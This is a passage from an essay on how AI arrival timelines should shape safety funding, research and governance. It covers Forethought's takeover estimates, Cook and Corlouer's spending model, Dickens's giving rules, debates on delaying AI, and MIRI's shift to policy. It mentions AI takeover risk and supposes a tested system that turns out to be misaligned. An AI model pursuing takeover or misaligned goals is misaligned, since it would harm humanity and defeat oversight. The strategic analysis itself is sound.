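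MacAskill's totals are much lower than Taylor's, mainly because he gives some weight to the idea that very few starting values would lead to a near-best future. The comparison between dates depends only on the ratios, so this difference hardly matters here. Both rate 2035 highest. Taylor's estimates make the future without a takeover worth 29% more for a 2035 arrival than for a 2027 arrival, and MacAskill's make it worth 54% more.

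Someone who wants to prevent a takeover should therefore focus on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk by at least 29% more there than in the 2035 scenario, by Taylor's figures, or 54% more, by MacAskill's. For example, if they could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, they would need to cut it in the 2027 scenario by about 1.3 points using Taylor's figures or 1.5 using MacAskill's.

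The 2045 scenario has a lower value than 2035 in both columns, though Taylor's total for 2045 looks like a mistake. Taylor's four figures for that date multiply to 0.16. Using that total would reduce Taylor's gap between 2035 and 2045 from 93% to 75%, but the ranking of the three dates would stay the same.

Taylor and MacAskill call several of the inputs "illegible guesses". They had expected later arrival to be better, and changed their minds partly because they had not fully appreciated how much more likely China was to lead. They write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the short scenario first. The exact thresholds therefore deserve little weight. Someone choosing which date to prepare for still needs to consider how much a success at that date would be worth, as well as how easy it would be to achieve.

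The thresholds also leave out how likely each scenario is, which Forethought deliberately set aside. If the Metaculus forecasts for the periods before and after March 2028 roughly represent the 2027 and 2035 scenarios, the later scenario is twice as likely, and the required advantage rises from 1.29 or 1.54 times to about 2.6 or 3.1 times. If the chance of automated research by the end of 2027 is above 50%, as Lifland and colleagues now believe, the required advantage falls below 1.29 or 1.54 times. The choice of forecast therefore affects the required advantage more than the choice between Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates does.

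### Different advice for workers and funders

For takeover risk, Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start immediately should focus on the shorter timeline. If AI arrives by 2027, few others will have had time to help, and skilled people will be scarcer than money.

They advise funders to concentrate on scenarios with arrival dates closer to 2035. Funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before 2028, because new organisations need time to hire and train people. Money can also grow in the meantime. The effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year, and eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by between two and six. In a slower transition, funders might also be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems that do research and that humans can still control.

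They tentatively think that work to improve futures in which AI doesn't take over should focus on AI arriving in ten years or more. They think a takeover is less likely if AI arrives later, so this work is less likely to be wasted. They are unsure whether the work could also achieve more in that case. The field would understand the problems better by then, but it would probably have less influence over whoever was building the most advanced AI, especially if that was a government or a Chinese company.

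This advice is about where to put additional effort, and people can follow it without agreeing on a forecast. Delaney makes the same point about individuals in *What timelines to act on*, arguing that people at leading AI companies or in key government jobs should focus on very early arrival, while high-school students should focus on later dates, even if both groups assign the same probability to each date.

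Delaney tentatively suggests planning for the 30th percentile of a forecast, the date by which there is a 30% chance that AI has arrived. That date is about 1.3 years away under the short reference distribution, about 3 years under the middle one, and nearly 7 under the broad one. Delaney concedes that this simplifies the proper method, which is to weigh the effects across all dates. The rule is still useful to someone who needs a single planning date, because it gives a date earlier than the median without treating the earliest possible arrival as certain.

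### How the level of risk changes the answer

Delaney also describes two arguments that start from opposite beliefs about the danger. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall may believe that most of the remaining risk comes from AI arriving unusually early, and so should prepare for early arrival. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may believe humanity has a real chance only if AI arrives late, and so should prepare for late arrival.

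Both arguments make sense if effort changes the odds of success by a fixed proportion. The effect on the probability is then largest when success and failure are about equally likely, and tiny when either is nearly certain. For a small push, the effect is proportional to

P × (1 − P)

where P is the chance of success without the extra effort. Suppose a pessimist gives humanity a 2% chance if AI comes early and a 30% chance if it comes late. The same push then does about 11 times as much good in the late case. An optimist who gives humanity a 70% chance in the early case and 98% in the late case should conclude the reverse, by the same factor of 11.

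A difference that large would outweigh most of the other ratios in this debate. It also means that two people with the same timelines can reasonably prepare for different decades because they disagree about how hard alignment is. By this calculation, extra research by pessimists about alignment would achieve more if AI came late, even though they often cite short timelines as a reason for urgent technical work.

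### Where governance and technical work have the most leverage

Neither Cotton-Barratt nor Taylor and MacAskill compare governance with technical alignment work, so any conclusion about the split goes beyond what they argued.

Most technical alignment work aims to prevent a takeover, which Forethought places at two to ten years. It therefore advises skilled people who can start now to favour quick projects on current models. Forethought says detailed plans for reducing risk with techniques that already work are most valuable if AI comes soon.

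Even then, there is a partial defence of slow technical research. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that capable AI could take up an unfinished research agenda, and that people can direct the AI better if they already understand the problem. It applies this argument even to work that people alone could not make practical for decades. If a five-year project's unfinished results were worth a fifth of its full value to automated researchers, the project would keep 30% of its value under the short distribution instead of 13%. It would still have to be nearly three times as good as a one-year project to be the better choice.

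Governance work matters across a wider range of arrival dates. Delaney thinks work on the internal policies of AI companies can matter if AI arrives very soon, work on US government policy matters at almost any date, and work on policy in China and in middle powers such as Britain matters more if AI arrives later. For the longer scenarios, Taylor and MacAskill similarly favour building a safety community in China, or backing candidates for state and junior national offices, who need years to reach more powerful posts.

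Some governance work, such as a law requiring independent tests of dangerous models, is meant to prevent a takeover, just as technical safeguards are. The case for postponing work that improves the future without a takeover does not apply to it. Taylor's figures sometimes support focusing on early dates even for governance unrelated to takeover. A main example of such work is preventing AI-assisted coups, and Taylor puts the American coup risk at 22% in the 2027 scenario and 7% in 2045. After allowing for the other factors in the table, removing a given share of that risk would add about ten times as much value in 2027 as in 2045. The chance of avoiding a takeover would have to be ten times higher in 2045 to cancel this out. Someone working on limits to the private or presidential use of military AI should therefore probably not wait for the 2040s.

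Under Cotton-Barratt's first model, neglect may also favour early governance work. Non-technical staff grew much faster than technical staff in McAleese's count. If that continued, an extra governance worker's share of the total would shrink much faster than an extra technical researcher's, so governance would lose more leverage with each year that AI did not arrive. But the non-technical side started very small, so such fast growth probably won't last. Neglect also doesn't help if the work cannot finish in time. The argument therefore supports company rules, executive action and draft laws for a Congress ready to pass them, but it does little for a treaty that needs eight years.

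The shortage of skilled people weakens the case for funders to respond to short timelines with technical grants. Philanthropic funding for AI safety was on course to more than triple in 2026, and an extra $10 million may not produce many more good alignment researchers by 2028. Political campaigns can spend that much within a year, as the 2026 midterms showed, though that doesn't guarantee a useful law. A funder could also save the money to pay for automated research later, but in the 2027 scenario there would be little time to spend it while it could still make a difference.

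## A model that divides spending between research and influence

A funder who knows which arrival dates have the most leverage must still decide how much to spend each year and what to spend it on. Cook and Corlouer (2022) tried to answer both questions with one model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. In the model, a single funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk and divides it between "research" and "influence" to maximise the chance that AGI goes well.

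Research and influence roughly correspond to technical alignment work and governance work. Research is whatever would help if the funder already had full control of the AI system, such as technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence is control over how AGI is developed, whether through laws or personal connections with developers. Persuading a company to install a safeguard would count as influence, even if an engineer did the persuading.

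### How money, research and influence grow

The model tracks the amounts of money (M), research (R) and influence (I) that the funder has built up. If x is yearly spending on research and y is yearly spending on influence, the equations with the best guesses filled in are:

Yearly change in M = r × M − x − y

Yearly change in R = x^0.3 − 0.03 × R

Yearly change in I = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I

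The growth rate of money, r, starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%, the historical return on large American shares.

The exponents on x and y determine how quickly returns diminish. Doubling research spending produces new research only 23% faster, because 2^0.3 is 1.23. Doubling influence spending produces new influence 15% faster.

The final terms represent depreciation. Research loses about 3% of its value a year, so its half-life is about 23 years. Influence has a half-life of about 2.8 years, because the developers the funder can sway may fall behind and new ones may appear.

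Competition (c) makes influence more expensive over time. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that it would eventually buy 2% as much. The I^0.3 term has the opposite effect, since people who already have influence find it easier to gain more. The full research equation has a similar term, but Cook and Corlouer guessed that its exponent was zero, so it drops out here. A bigger field offers more problems to work on in parallel, but newcomers also have more to learn.

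### From preparedness to success

Research and influence combine into a single number, preparedness. Cook and Corlouer call it S, which has nothing to do with the survival probability S(L):

S = (0.6 × R^ρ + 0.4 × I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ sets how easily research and influence can replace each other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and as ρ falls, a shortage of either holds preparedness back more. Cook and Corlouer chose 0.3 because they think the problem is mainly technical but that nobody can solve it in practice without influencing developers.

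Suppose a funder can divide 100 units between research and influence. With ρ at 0.3, putting all 100 into research gives a preparedness of 18, while an even split gives 50. With ρ at 1, all research gives 60 and the even split still gives 50. Whether the funder should specialise therefore depends on ρ.

The chance of success if AGI arrives at a given moment is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

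Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l(S − S0)))

S0 is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance of success, and l sets how steep the curve is. (The original appendix misprints this formula. The version on the forum LessWrong, also called *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, has it right.)

Cook and Corlouer tested three levels of difficulty. If AGI had arrived in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The chance also rose more slowly with preparedness when the problem was harder. Their figures imply that the funder would need about 5 more units of preparedness to reach a 50% chance in the easy case, 22 in the medium case and 64 in the hard case.

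The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive, so the goal is the chance of success averaged over all arrival dates:

U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

Here p(t) is the timeline distribution. The last term is a 2% yearly discount for other disasters that could make the work useless. A computer then searches for the spending schedule with the highest U, though it may not always find it.

### Where the numbers come from

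| Input | Research | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent on spending | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.6) | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.5) |
| Exponent on the existing amount | 0 (−1.5 to 1) | 0.3 (−0.75 to 1) |
| Half-life in years | 23 (3.5 to 69) | 2.8 (0.2 to 4.6) |
| Weight in preparedness | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Brackets show 90% confidence ranges. Yearly decay rates have been converted into half-lives. The estimates are Cook's, and Corlouer does not necessarily endorse them. Cook reports spending at least five minutes thinking about each one, and sometimes only five.

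The model's research half-life of 23 years looks too long. Cook asked how much of the research on 2022's language models would still be useful if AGI did not arrive until 2050, and guessed between 1% and 30%. Over the 38-year period in the calculation, that implies a half-life of about 6 to 22 years, so 23 is just above the top of that range. Cook was imagining a field that worked only on language models, which was an exaggeration in 2022 but is much closer to the truth now.

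### How fast to spend

The table shows the average share of capital that the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030. The figures in brackets are the improvement in U over a plan that spends 2% of capital a year on research and 2% on influence.

| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38%) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
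| Medium | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
| Hard | 35% (12%) | 8% (6%) | 5% (2%) |

The spending rates are approximate, and Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures for the hard case in different places. All the rates are higher than their estimate of funders' actual rate in 2022, which was at most 3% a year.

Spending is fastest when the problem is hard and time is short, and slowest when the problem is hard and time is long. This is probably because a funder facing a hard problem starts on the flat part of the success curve, where a little more preparedness hardly helps. With decades available, it makes sense to let the money grow and climb the steep part later, but eight years is too short for that.

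Cook and Corlouer found that saving for a late arrival only occasionally made sense for someone who expected AGI soon. This partly answers the pessimists in the previous section who would prepare for a late arrival because an early one looks hopeless. In Cook and Corlouer's example of a case where saving did make sense, the initial chance of success was 0.1%, other disasters were unlikely, and research could largely replace influence.

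They also found cases where a funder with a median of 2050 should spend heavily straight away. This happened when research was a poor replacement for influence, and influence either decayed quickly or soon became expensive.

Cook later tested simple plans with nearly all the inputs uncertain. The best fixed spending rate was 4–6% of capital a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards. These rates are much lower than most in the table, so the case for spending a quarter or a third of capital each year depends on being fairly confident about the inputs.

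### Why the split stays roughly even

In all nine cases, the funder should spend about half on research and half on influence. Influence spending falls off faster in later decades, probably because competition makes influence expensive. Taken at face value, the model implies that timelines should affect the pace of spending far more than the split between research and influence.

This balance depends largely on the steeply diminishing returns that Cook and Corlouer assumed. Suppose research and influence both had an exponent of 0.25 and deserved equal spending. If influence then became twice as valuable, its share should rise from 50% to about 72%. If both exponents were 0.8, it should rise to 97%. Cook and Corlouer warn that different assumptions about diminishing returns could easily change the split. The test with uncertain inputs can't resolve this, because it assumed an even split.

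The balance also depends on ρ, which sets how easily research and influence can substitute for each other. When Cook and Corlouer made them perfect substitutes, nearly all the money went to research, which decays more slowly and has weaker diminishing returns. When the two were very poor substitutes, the funder had to spend quickly to build up influence, which was scarcer at the start. Someone choosing the split should therefore think harder about whether companies would adopt good safety research without pressure than about whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2040.

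### What a better forecast is worth

Forecasting takes time that people could spend on other work, so it matters how much a better forecast would improve their plans. Cook (2022) used the same model to estimate this in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, comparing a short-timelines distribution with a median of 2027 to the Metaculus forecast of the time, which had a median of 2039.

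If a funder is sure of the later distribution but the short one is right, switching to the best plan for the short distribution raises U by 20%. If the funder is sure of the short distribution but the later one is right, switching to the best plan for the later one raises U by 35%. (Cook's summary rounds 35% to 40% and swaps which mistake each figure belongs to, but the detailed results match the order here.) The second mistake is probably worse because a funder who spends too early loses years of investment growth, whereas one who has saved too much can still spend faster.

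If the funder's confidence in the short distribution changes by less than ten percentage points, revising the plan improves it little or not at all. Even a change from 40% to 60% makes very little difference.

Forecasting is therefore most valuable to people who are already very confident, particularly those spending fast because they expect AGI soon. Someone torn between 2028 and 2035 should probably stop refining the forecast and start the work. But these figures measure the gain from changing the model's spending plan, and since the split between research and influence is about even in every case, most of that gain probably comes from changing how fast the money is spent. A funder who is confident but wrong about timelines could also support the wrong kind of governance, such as a treaty that arrives too late, and the model can't account for that harm.

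### If institutions are slow but lasting

In the model, spending on influence has an immediate effect that fades quickly. Many people who work on governance would say instead that institutions take years to build and then last.

The evidence on laws and company commitments supports both views. Anthropic's commitment to pause lasted 29 months and Biden's executive order lasted less than 15, so a half-life of 2.8 years is reasonable, or even generous, for company commitments and executive action.

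Laws can last much longer than Cook's range for influence suggests. In *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?*, zdgroff (2023) studied more than 800 policies on which American states had held close referendums since 1900. Comparing narrow wins with narrow losses is a good test because the two groups should be otherwise similar. A century later, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. The effect of passing a policy had a half-life of about 50 years, while the top of Cook's range is 4.6 years.

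An AI law would probably not keep its value for that long. zdgroff found that policies were less likely to persist if they attracted a lot of interest or were easier to negotiate over, and both descriptions fit AI. New technology could also make a law useless while it was still in force. But one of Cook and Corlouer's main reasons for expecting influence to fade was that one company can overtake another, and that wouldn't reduce the value of a law that covers every large developer.

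The next table shows why this matters for the split. For each of the three reference distributions, it gives the average share of work started today that would still be in place when transformative AI arrives.

| Work started today | Short | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research as in the model | 92% | 81% | 63% |
| Influence as in the model | 57% | 32% | 15% |
| Influence with a two-year lag | 32% | 32% | 19% |
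| Influence with a two-year lag and a 50-year half-life | 48% | 74% | 75% |

Under Cook and Corlouer's assumptions, influence keeps the most value relative to research when timelines are short. In the short case, the share of its value that influence keeps is 62% of the share that research keeps, compared with 24% in the broad case. If influence is slow but lasting, the pattern reverses, with 52% in the short case and 119% in the broad case.

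Whether short timelines favour research or influence depends on which kind of influence the funder is buying. Good relationships with today's companies are most useful if AI comes soon, while a law or an agency is a better investment if AI comes later. The calculation covers only work started now and assumes that research has no lag, which overstates the value of slow theoretical work.

Leaving out the lag overstates the value of influence when timelines are short. In the table, adding a two-year lag cuts that value from 57% to 32% in the short case. In the broad case, the lag raises it slightly, because the influence arrives later and has had less time to fade. Assuming fast decay understates the value of influence, and the error grows as timelines get longer.

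### What else the model leaves out

The model assumes that the funder cannot change when AGI arrives. This biases the model towards research, because some spending on influence could delay AI. Cook and Corlouer agreed that allowing for delay would raise the share spent on influence. They expected the change to be small, especially if AGI arrives early, because they doubted that funders could delay AGI by much.

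They considered the omission of outside research the model's biggest weakness, particularly for people with long timelines. Universities and AI companies do safety research that the funder doesn't pay for. Leaving it out makes the funder's own research look more necessary than it is, which also biases the split towards research. Outsiders spend money on influence too, but the model allows for that competition.

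The model also leaves out automated research. If funders postponed the research that AI will soon do cheaply, they could spend more of the early money on influence. Cook and Corlouer did not expect automation to matter much, which was a reasonable guess in 2022 but is harder to defend now.

Cook and Corlouer included an optional "fire alarm", a period just before AGI when the funder knows it is coming and can spend quickly. Being able to spend 10% of the money over six months raised U by 36%, and 20% over a year raised it by 56%. This seems to support preparing for a crisis in advance, but the exact figures deserve little trust. Cook and Corlouer assumed that research spending would achieve less in an emergency, so they lowered its exponent from 0.3 to 0.05. The effect of that change depends on the unit of money. For spending of $500 million a year, it cuts research output by about 79% if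 the formula counts in millions, but raises it by 19% if the formula counts in billions. They counted in millions, so the change reduced output, as they intended. The main results don't use the fire alarm.

### Dickens's simpler models

A model with around 40 adjustable inputs is hard to check, so comparing it with a simpler one is useful. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, Dickens (2021) considered donors who choose once a decade how much to spend on safety research. In this model, humanity survives if the donors have paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, but they don't know how much is enough.

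With a median arrival date around 2050, spending under the best plan peaked at about 3% of capital a year. With a median of ten years, it was 5% a year for the first decade, and with a median of 100 years, it was zero for the first 50 years. Shorter timelines again meant faster spending, but the rates were much lower than Cook and Corlouer's.

One reason is that Dickens assigned value to money left over after AGI. In an earlier version of the model, which ignored leftover money, spending took up a much larger share of the budget each decade. A reader objected that leftover money hardly matters compared with whether humanity survives. I find this objection persuasive for a donor who cares mainly about preventing catastrophe.

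Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, used an even simpler rule to plan his own giving. He would like to give the same amount every year until AI makes his money irrelevant. If he knew that this would happen in five years, he would give 20% of his starting wealth a year, and if he knew it would take ten, he would give 10%. If the two dates are equally likely, he splits the money between the two plans, which means giving 15% a year for five years and then 5% a year for another five. With a full distribution:

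Share given in year T = sum of p(t)/t over every arrival date t from T onwards

With a median of seven years, he would give about 20% of his starting wealth in the first year and less each year after that. For the three reference distributions, the same rule leads to first-year donations of about 56% in the short case, 29% in the middle case and 15% in the broad case. He recommends recalculating every year, since each year without transformative AI changes the forecast.

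The rule doesn't account for investment returns and assumes that spreading donations evenly is sensible. None of Dickens's models separates research from influence, so they can support Cook and Corlouer's conclusion about the pace of spending but not the one about the split.

### Inputs that are out of date

Cook and Corlouer published their model in October 2022, and some of its inputs were wrong within weeks. They estimated that $4 billion was available for AI risk, based partly on Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion fortune. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed that November.

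The figure is now too low for a different reason. The funders on Manifund's list expected to spend $1.85 billion on AI safety in 2026 alone, nearly half of Cook and Corlouer's estimate of the entire stock of capital. Much more may come from Anthropic's seven co-founders, who say they will give away 80% of their shares. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values that 80% at $112 billion, based on the price in the company's November stock market listing. Cook and Corlouer assumed that 15% of effective altruist money would go to AI risk. If the same share of the co-founders' donations did, it would be almost $17 billion. But nobody has promised such a share, and Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that the founders can withdraw the pledge and that its value depends on the share price.

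The best plan depends on how much capital the funder has. With ten times the capital, U rose from 0.32 to 0.67 in the model, and the funder spent at a much higher rate because it could quickly reach the steep part of the success curve. With a tenth of the capital, U fell to 0.09 and the funder saved more.

The timelines are out of date too. A median of 2030 was about eight years away in 2022, so even Cook and Corlouer's shortest case falls between the middle and broad reference distributions. Their main results don't cover anything close to the short one, so someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 should not treat 35% a year as an upper limit.

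How fast money will grow is also less clear. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson suggest that a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously could plausibly earn 10 to 100 times their investment. They argue that AGI is not a hard deadline for spending, and that most of the money would do more good during the period of very fast AI progress, when AI workers could replace scarce staff. But MacAskill worries that giving well on a large scale may require years of practical experience, which AI can't speed up, so funders who wait might have the money without knowing how to use it.

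*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) gives Manifund's reply to a draft by MacAskill. The draft suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of their budget before the end of 2029, and Manifund thought 30–50% was better. That is roughly 9–15% of the starting budget a year, well within Cook and Corlouer's range. Carol N argues that most future donors already hold AI shares, so their wealth will grow just as fast as the donor's. A billion dollars might be half of all the funding this year, but after growing tenfold it could be about 1% of a much larger total. This argument seems right for work that needs to be finished before transformative AI, because early funding is worth more to that work than a larger sum later.

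The guess that influence would become more expensive is one of those from 2022 that have held up better. Carol N puts total spending on the 2026 American elections at $20 billion, and groups such as Leading the Future now campaign specifically on AI. As AI becomes a bigger political issue, more companies and campaign groups will compete for the same politicians' attention. A funder who thinks AGI is decades away may therefore still do better to pay for some political work now, if the results will last.

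## Governance as a way to delay AI

The funder in Cook and Corlouer's model could not change when AGI arrives, but many people who work on AI governance want to delay it. If they succeed, every slower project also gains time. Delaying every arrival date in the short reference distribution by one year would raise a three-year project's chance of finishing in time from 31% to 50%.

### How much delay is worth a year of research

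Suppose N people do technical alignment work. One more researcher adds one person-year of research a year. If that person instead spends the year delaying AI by d years, each of the N researchers gets d more years, which adds N × d person-years. The two choices are equally good when

N × d = 1, or d = 1/N

With 1,000 researchers, the break-even delay is a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours. With the 600 technical staff in McAleese's 2025 count, it is about 15 hours.

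With 1,000 researchers, a campaign has to delay AI by about nine hours for each person-year it takes. One that takes 100 person-years therefore has to delay AI by about five weeks, or have a 10% chance of delaying it by a year.

The formula assumes that the delay is real. If a law stops one company and a rival builds the same system on the original date, researchers gain no time. It also assumes that researchers use the time well, which they might not if a ban on training advanced models also kept them from studying such models. Finally, it assumes that the obstacle to success is a lack of research. If companies already had a safe method and refused to use it, another year of research would achieve little.

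The 1/N figure applies to an average researcher. Someone who does 2% of the field's useful work would have to delay AI by about a week for each year away from research, while someone a tenth as productive as the average would have to delay it by less than an hour. The formula undervalues delay in one respect, because extra time allows more research steps to be done one after another, and adding researchers does not.

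If a delay is valued by the person-years of research it adds, its value depends on its length and the number of researchers. With 1,000 researchers, a nine-hour delay is worth one person-year whether AI arrives in 2028 or 2040. Short timelines therefore favour delay only under a further assumption, such as that the remaining research is limited more by time than by the number of people.

There is also a limit to how many people should work on delay, because somebody has to use the time they gain. Suppose x of the N people work on delay for T years, and each person-year of their work delays AI by k years. The others then complete this much research:

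Total research = (N − x) × T × (1 + k × x)

The total is highest when x = (N − 1/k)/2. If delay work only breaks even, nobody should do it. If it achieves twice the break-even delay, 25% of the people should do it, and at five times the break-even delay, 40% should. The share never exceeds half, however effective the work is. This assumes that everyone is equally good at research and that people who work on delay don't return to research later.

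### Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez on buying time

In *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022), Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez recommended that 40–60% of alignment researchers work on buying time, and thought that only about 20% were doing so. They expected AGI in 5 to 15 years and doubted that existing approaches to alignment would work.

They roughly estimated that an hour spent on buying time would gain between 1.5 and 5 hours of research, adjusted for quality. In the simple model above, that would justify moving 17–40% of researchers, somewhat fewer than they recommended. However, they considered the estimate conservative and were still revising it.

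Part of the difference comes from which researchers would move to delaying AI. They found it plausible that the best alignment researchers are more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. If so, the less valuable half of the field could stop doing research with little loss. They wanted people with promising ideas to continue, and people who had tried for a while without success to work on delaying AI so that the others had more time. They conceded that it is very hard to tell which junior researchers will become exceptional.

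Larsen and colleagues' most important argument is that a year gained shortly before transformative AI is worth more than a year gained now. Suppose a company is about to release a system that could lead to transformative AI, finds in testing that the system is misaligned, and stops and warns its rivals. Larsen and colleagues call the time gained in this way "end time". By then the field will be larger and will understand the problem better, and researchers will know what kind of system they have to make safe. They may also have capable AI to help them. Larsen and colleagues thought a year of research with such help could plausibly be worth 5 to 10 times as much as a year of research in 2022.

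The break-even delay would fall from nine hours to just over three if the field grew from 1,000 researchers to about 2,700 over three years, which is the 40% annual growth in McAleese's headcounts. If AI assistance also made researchers five times as productive, the delay would fall to about 40 minutes.

Most of the work they proposed did not involve governments, with which they said they had little experience. They wanted more meetings between safety researchers and AI companies, papers that demonstrated theoretical dangers in real systems, and tests that could persuade a company to hold back a model. The testing project they praised, led by Beth Barnes, later became METR. Much of "buying time" is therefore technical work that succeeds only if a company or government acts on the results.

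### Objections to buying time

In the replies to Akash Wasil's copy of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called Linch pointed out that perhaps 300 people worked on alignment and 30,000 on making AI more capable. At that ratio, working to delay AI looked a hundred times less efficient per person than safety research.

Another user, Emrik, replied with the break-even argument, saying that the number of people building AI cancels out because it lowers the chance of success for both kinds of work. With 300 alignment researchers, a year of work on delaying AI has to delay it by only 0.3% of a year, or just over a day, to break even. Linch answered that companies would happily install a cheap safety method but would resist a request to stop, and that the resistance would grow with the number of people who had a stake in AI.

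Emrik is right about how much delay is enough, and Linch is right that opposition makes each hour of delay harder to get. But the size of the opposing workforce matters most to someone trying to persuade researchers one by one. A limit on computing power would bind 30,000 researchers as easily as 3,000, although their employers would lobby against it. Emrik later became much less optimistic about buying time, but still thought it was a high priority to investigate.

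A more serious problem is that a careful developer may slow down and lose its lead to a careless one. Companies use this argument themselves. In a report on a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, Fortune (2026) describes the theory that a company has to develop advanced AI first because no rival would act as responsibly.

Larsen and colleagues replied that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others were probably more than six months ahead of less careful competitors, and that some measures, such as outside audits, could slow everyone. They also accepted some risk of a worse developer winning, because they thought the main danger was that nobody would have a solution to alignment. Larsen still considered the objection the best argument against buying time. It has become stronger since 2022 because the leading companies are now close together. If a company with a three-month lead stops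 for a year, safety researchers gain at most three months before a rival takes the lead. The objection applies much less to a rule that covers every developer.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, feared that most attempts to delay AI would backfire. He thought buying time might be the best use of his own time, but that the world would get much worse if many people tried to do the same. Campaigners are tempted to exaggerate, and telling people how powerful AI will become can make them want to build it. He also thought that safety-minded people who had joined AI companies to gain influence had mainly helped those companies build AGI faster. This means that d in the formula can be negative. Technical research can also speed AI up, as RLHF arguably did.

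The alignment researcher John Wentworth raised narrower doubts with Larsen in a discussion of the post. He thought that most of the value lay in working out who had to make which decisions and then talking to those people, and that general outreach to a company's staff was a weak substitute. Someone who sells software to hospitals, he suggested, should find out who buys it at each hospital rather than advertise in medical magazines.

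Larsen largely agreed, but thought that a company would handle an unexpected crisis better if its ordinary employees understood the danger. They estimated that OpenAI had about 100 employees, so Wentworth accepted that someone could talk to all of them. He doubted that this would make the company as a whole more sensible, because people in larger organisations respond to what earns them a promotion. OpenAI now employs thousands, which makes his doubt more persuasive. Wentworth also mentioned that Elon Musk, an early and famous convert to worrying about AI, responded by helping to found OpenAI.

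Wentworth's advice favours requests that outsiders can check. Outsiders can easily see whether a company has stopped publishing its methods for making AI more capable, but would find it much harder to tell whether its culture has improved. The advice also favours learning how decisions get made, which takes experience. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, complained that the post reinvented AI governance under a new name without learning what people in that field already knew. He thought an influx of people who understood neither the technical problem nor the politics could easily do harm.

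### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI, which had worked on agent foundations, announced in January 2024 that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the organisation had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and more hopeful that governments could agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

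The hope came from events in 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote an article for *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, and it was the most visited page on the magazine's website for a week. Later that year, Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum by asking the guests, including MIRI's chief executive, how likely AI was to lead to a doomsday scenario. MIRI had not expected politicians to take the question so seriously. It still thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but it considered every other plan it knew of even less likely to work.

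In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when AGI would arrive. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6. That was short by the standards of the time, but it falls between the middle and broad reference distributions. With a nine-year median and the middle distribution's spread, a five-year project keeps about 72% of its value. The forecast was a good reason to demote research only because MIRI also thought that the field was nowhere near a solution and could not move fast enough. In the discussion below the announcement, one defender of the change wrote that without this premise they would be much less keen on government intervention.

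Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed in a footnote to the announcement, where she argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium and long term. She wanted more technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards, and expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies than from major regulation in the following one to three years. She was at least partly right about the timing, since Congress has not passed the kind of law that MIRI wants. Later in 2024, she and Scher wrote the estimates of how long tools for verifying a treaty would take to develop, which is close to the work she had recommended.

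An outside critic thought that MIRI had given up on research too early, because perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever developed their own original approach to alignment. Many of them shared the same assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was too hard. Physicists also spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. This is a fair objection to the claim that alignment is hopeless, but it is less useful as a plan because nobody can count on a similar breakthrough before a deadline.

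MIRI also parted with its agent foundations team in 2024. One commenter on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter had drafted an open letter against the decision, arguing that AI might help finish this research. After talking to the team, the commenter decided that the team would do better in an organisation that believed in its work.

Since then MIRI has aimed, in the words of its communications strategy, to get the major powers to "shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide". Its governance researchers compared four possible futures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) and concluded that only one avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. In that future, countries build the means to switch off dangerous AI projects and then agree to a halt. The team published a draft treaty in November 2025. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, wrote a bestselling book for the general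 public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

MIRI has gained access to politicians. Yudkowsky and Soares briefed Senator Bernie Sanders on the risks of superintelligent AI, according to a summary of *MIRI Newsletter 125*. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) describes an online forum Sanders held on the subject in April 2026, where he said that Congress had held "no serious discussion about this existential threat". In September he unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) reports a push for a ban in Britain too.

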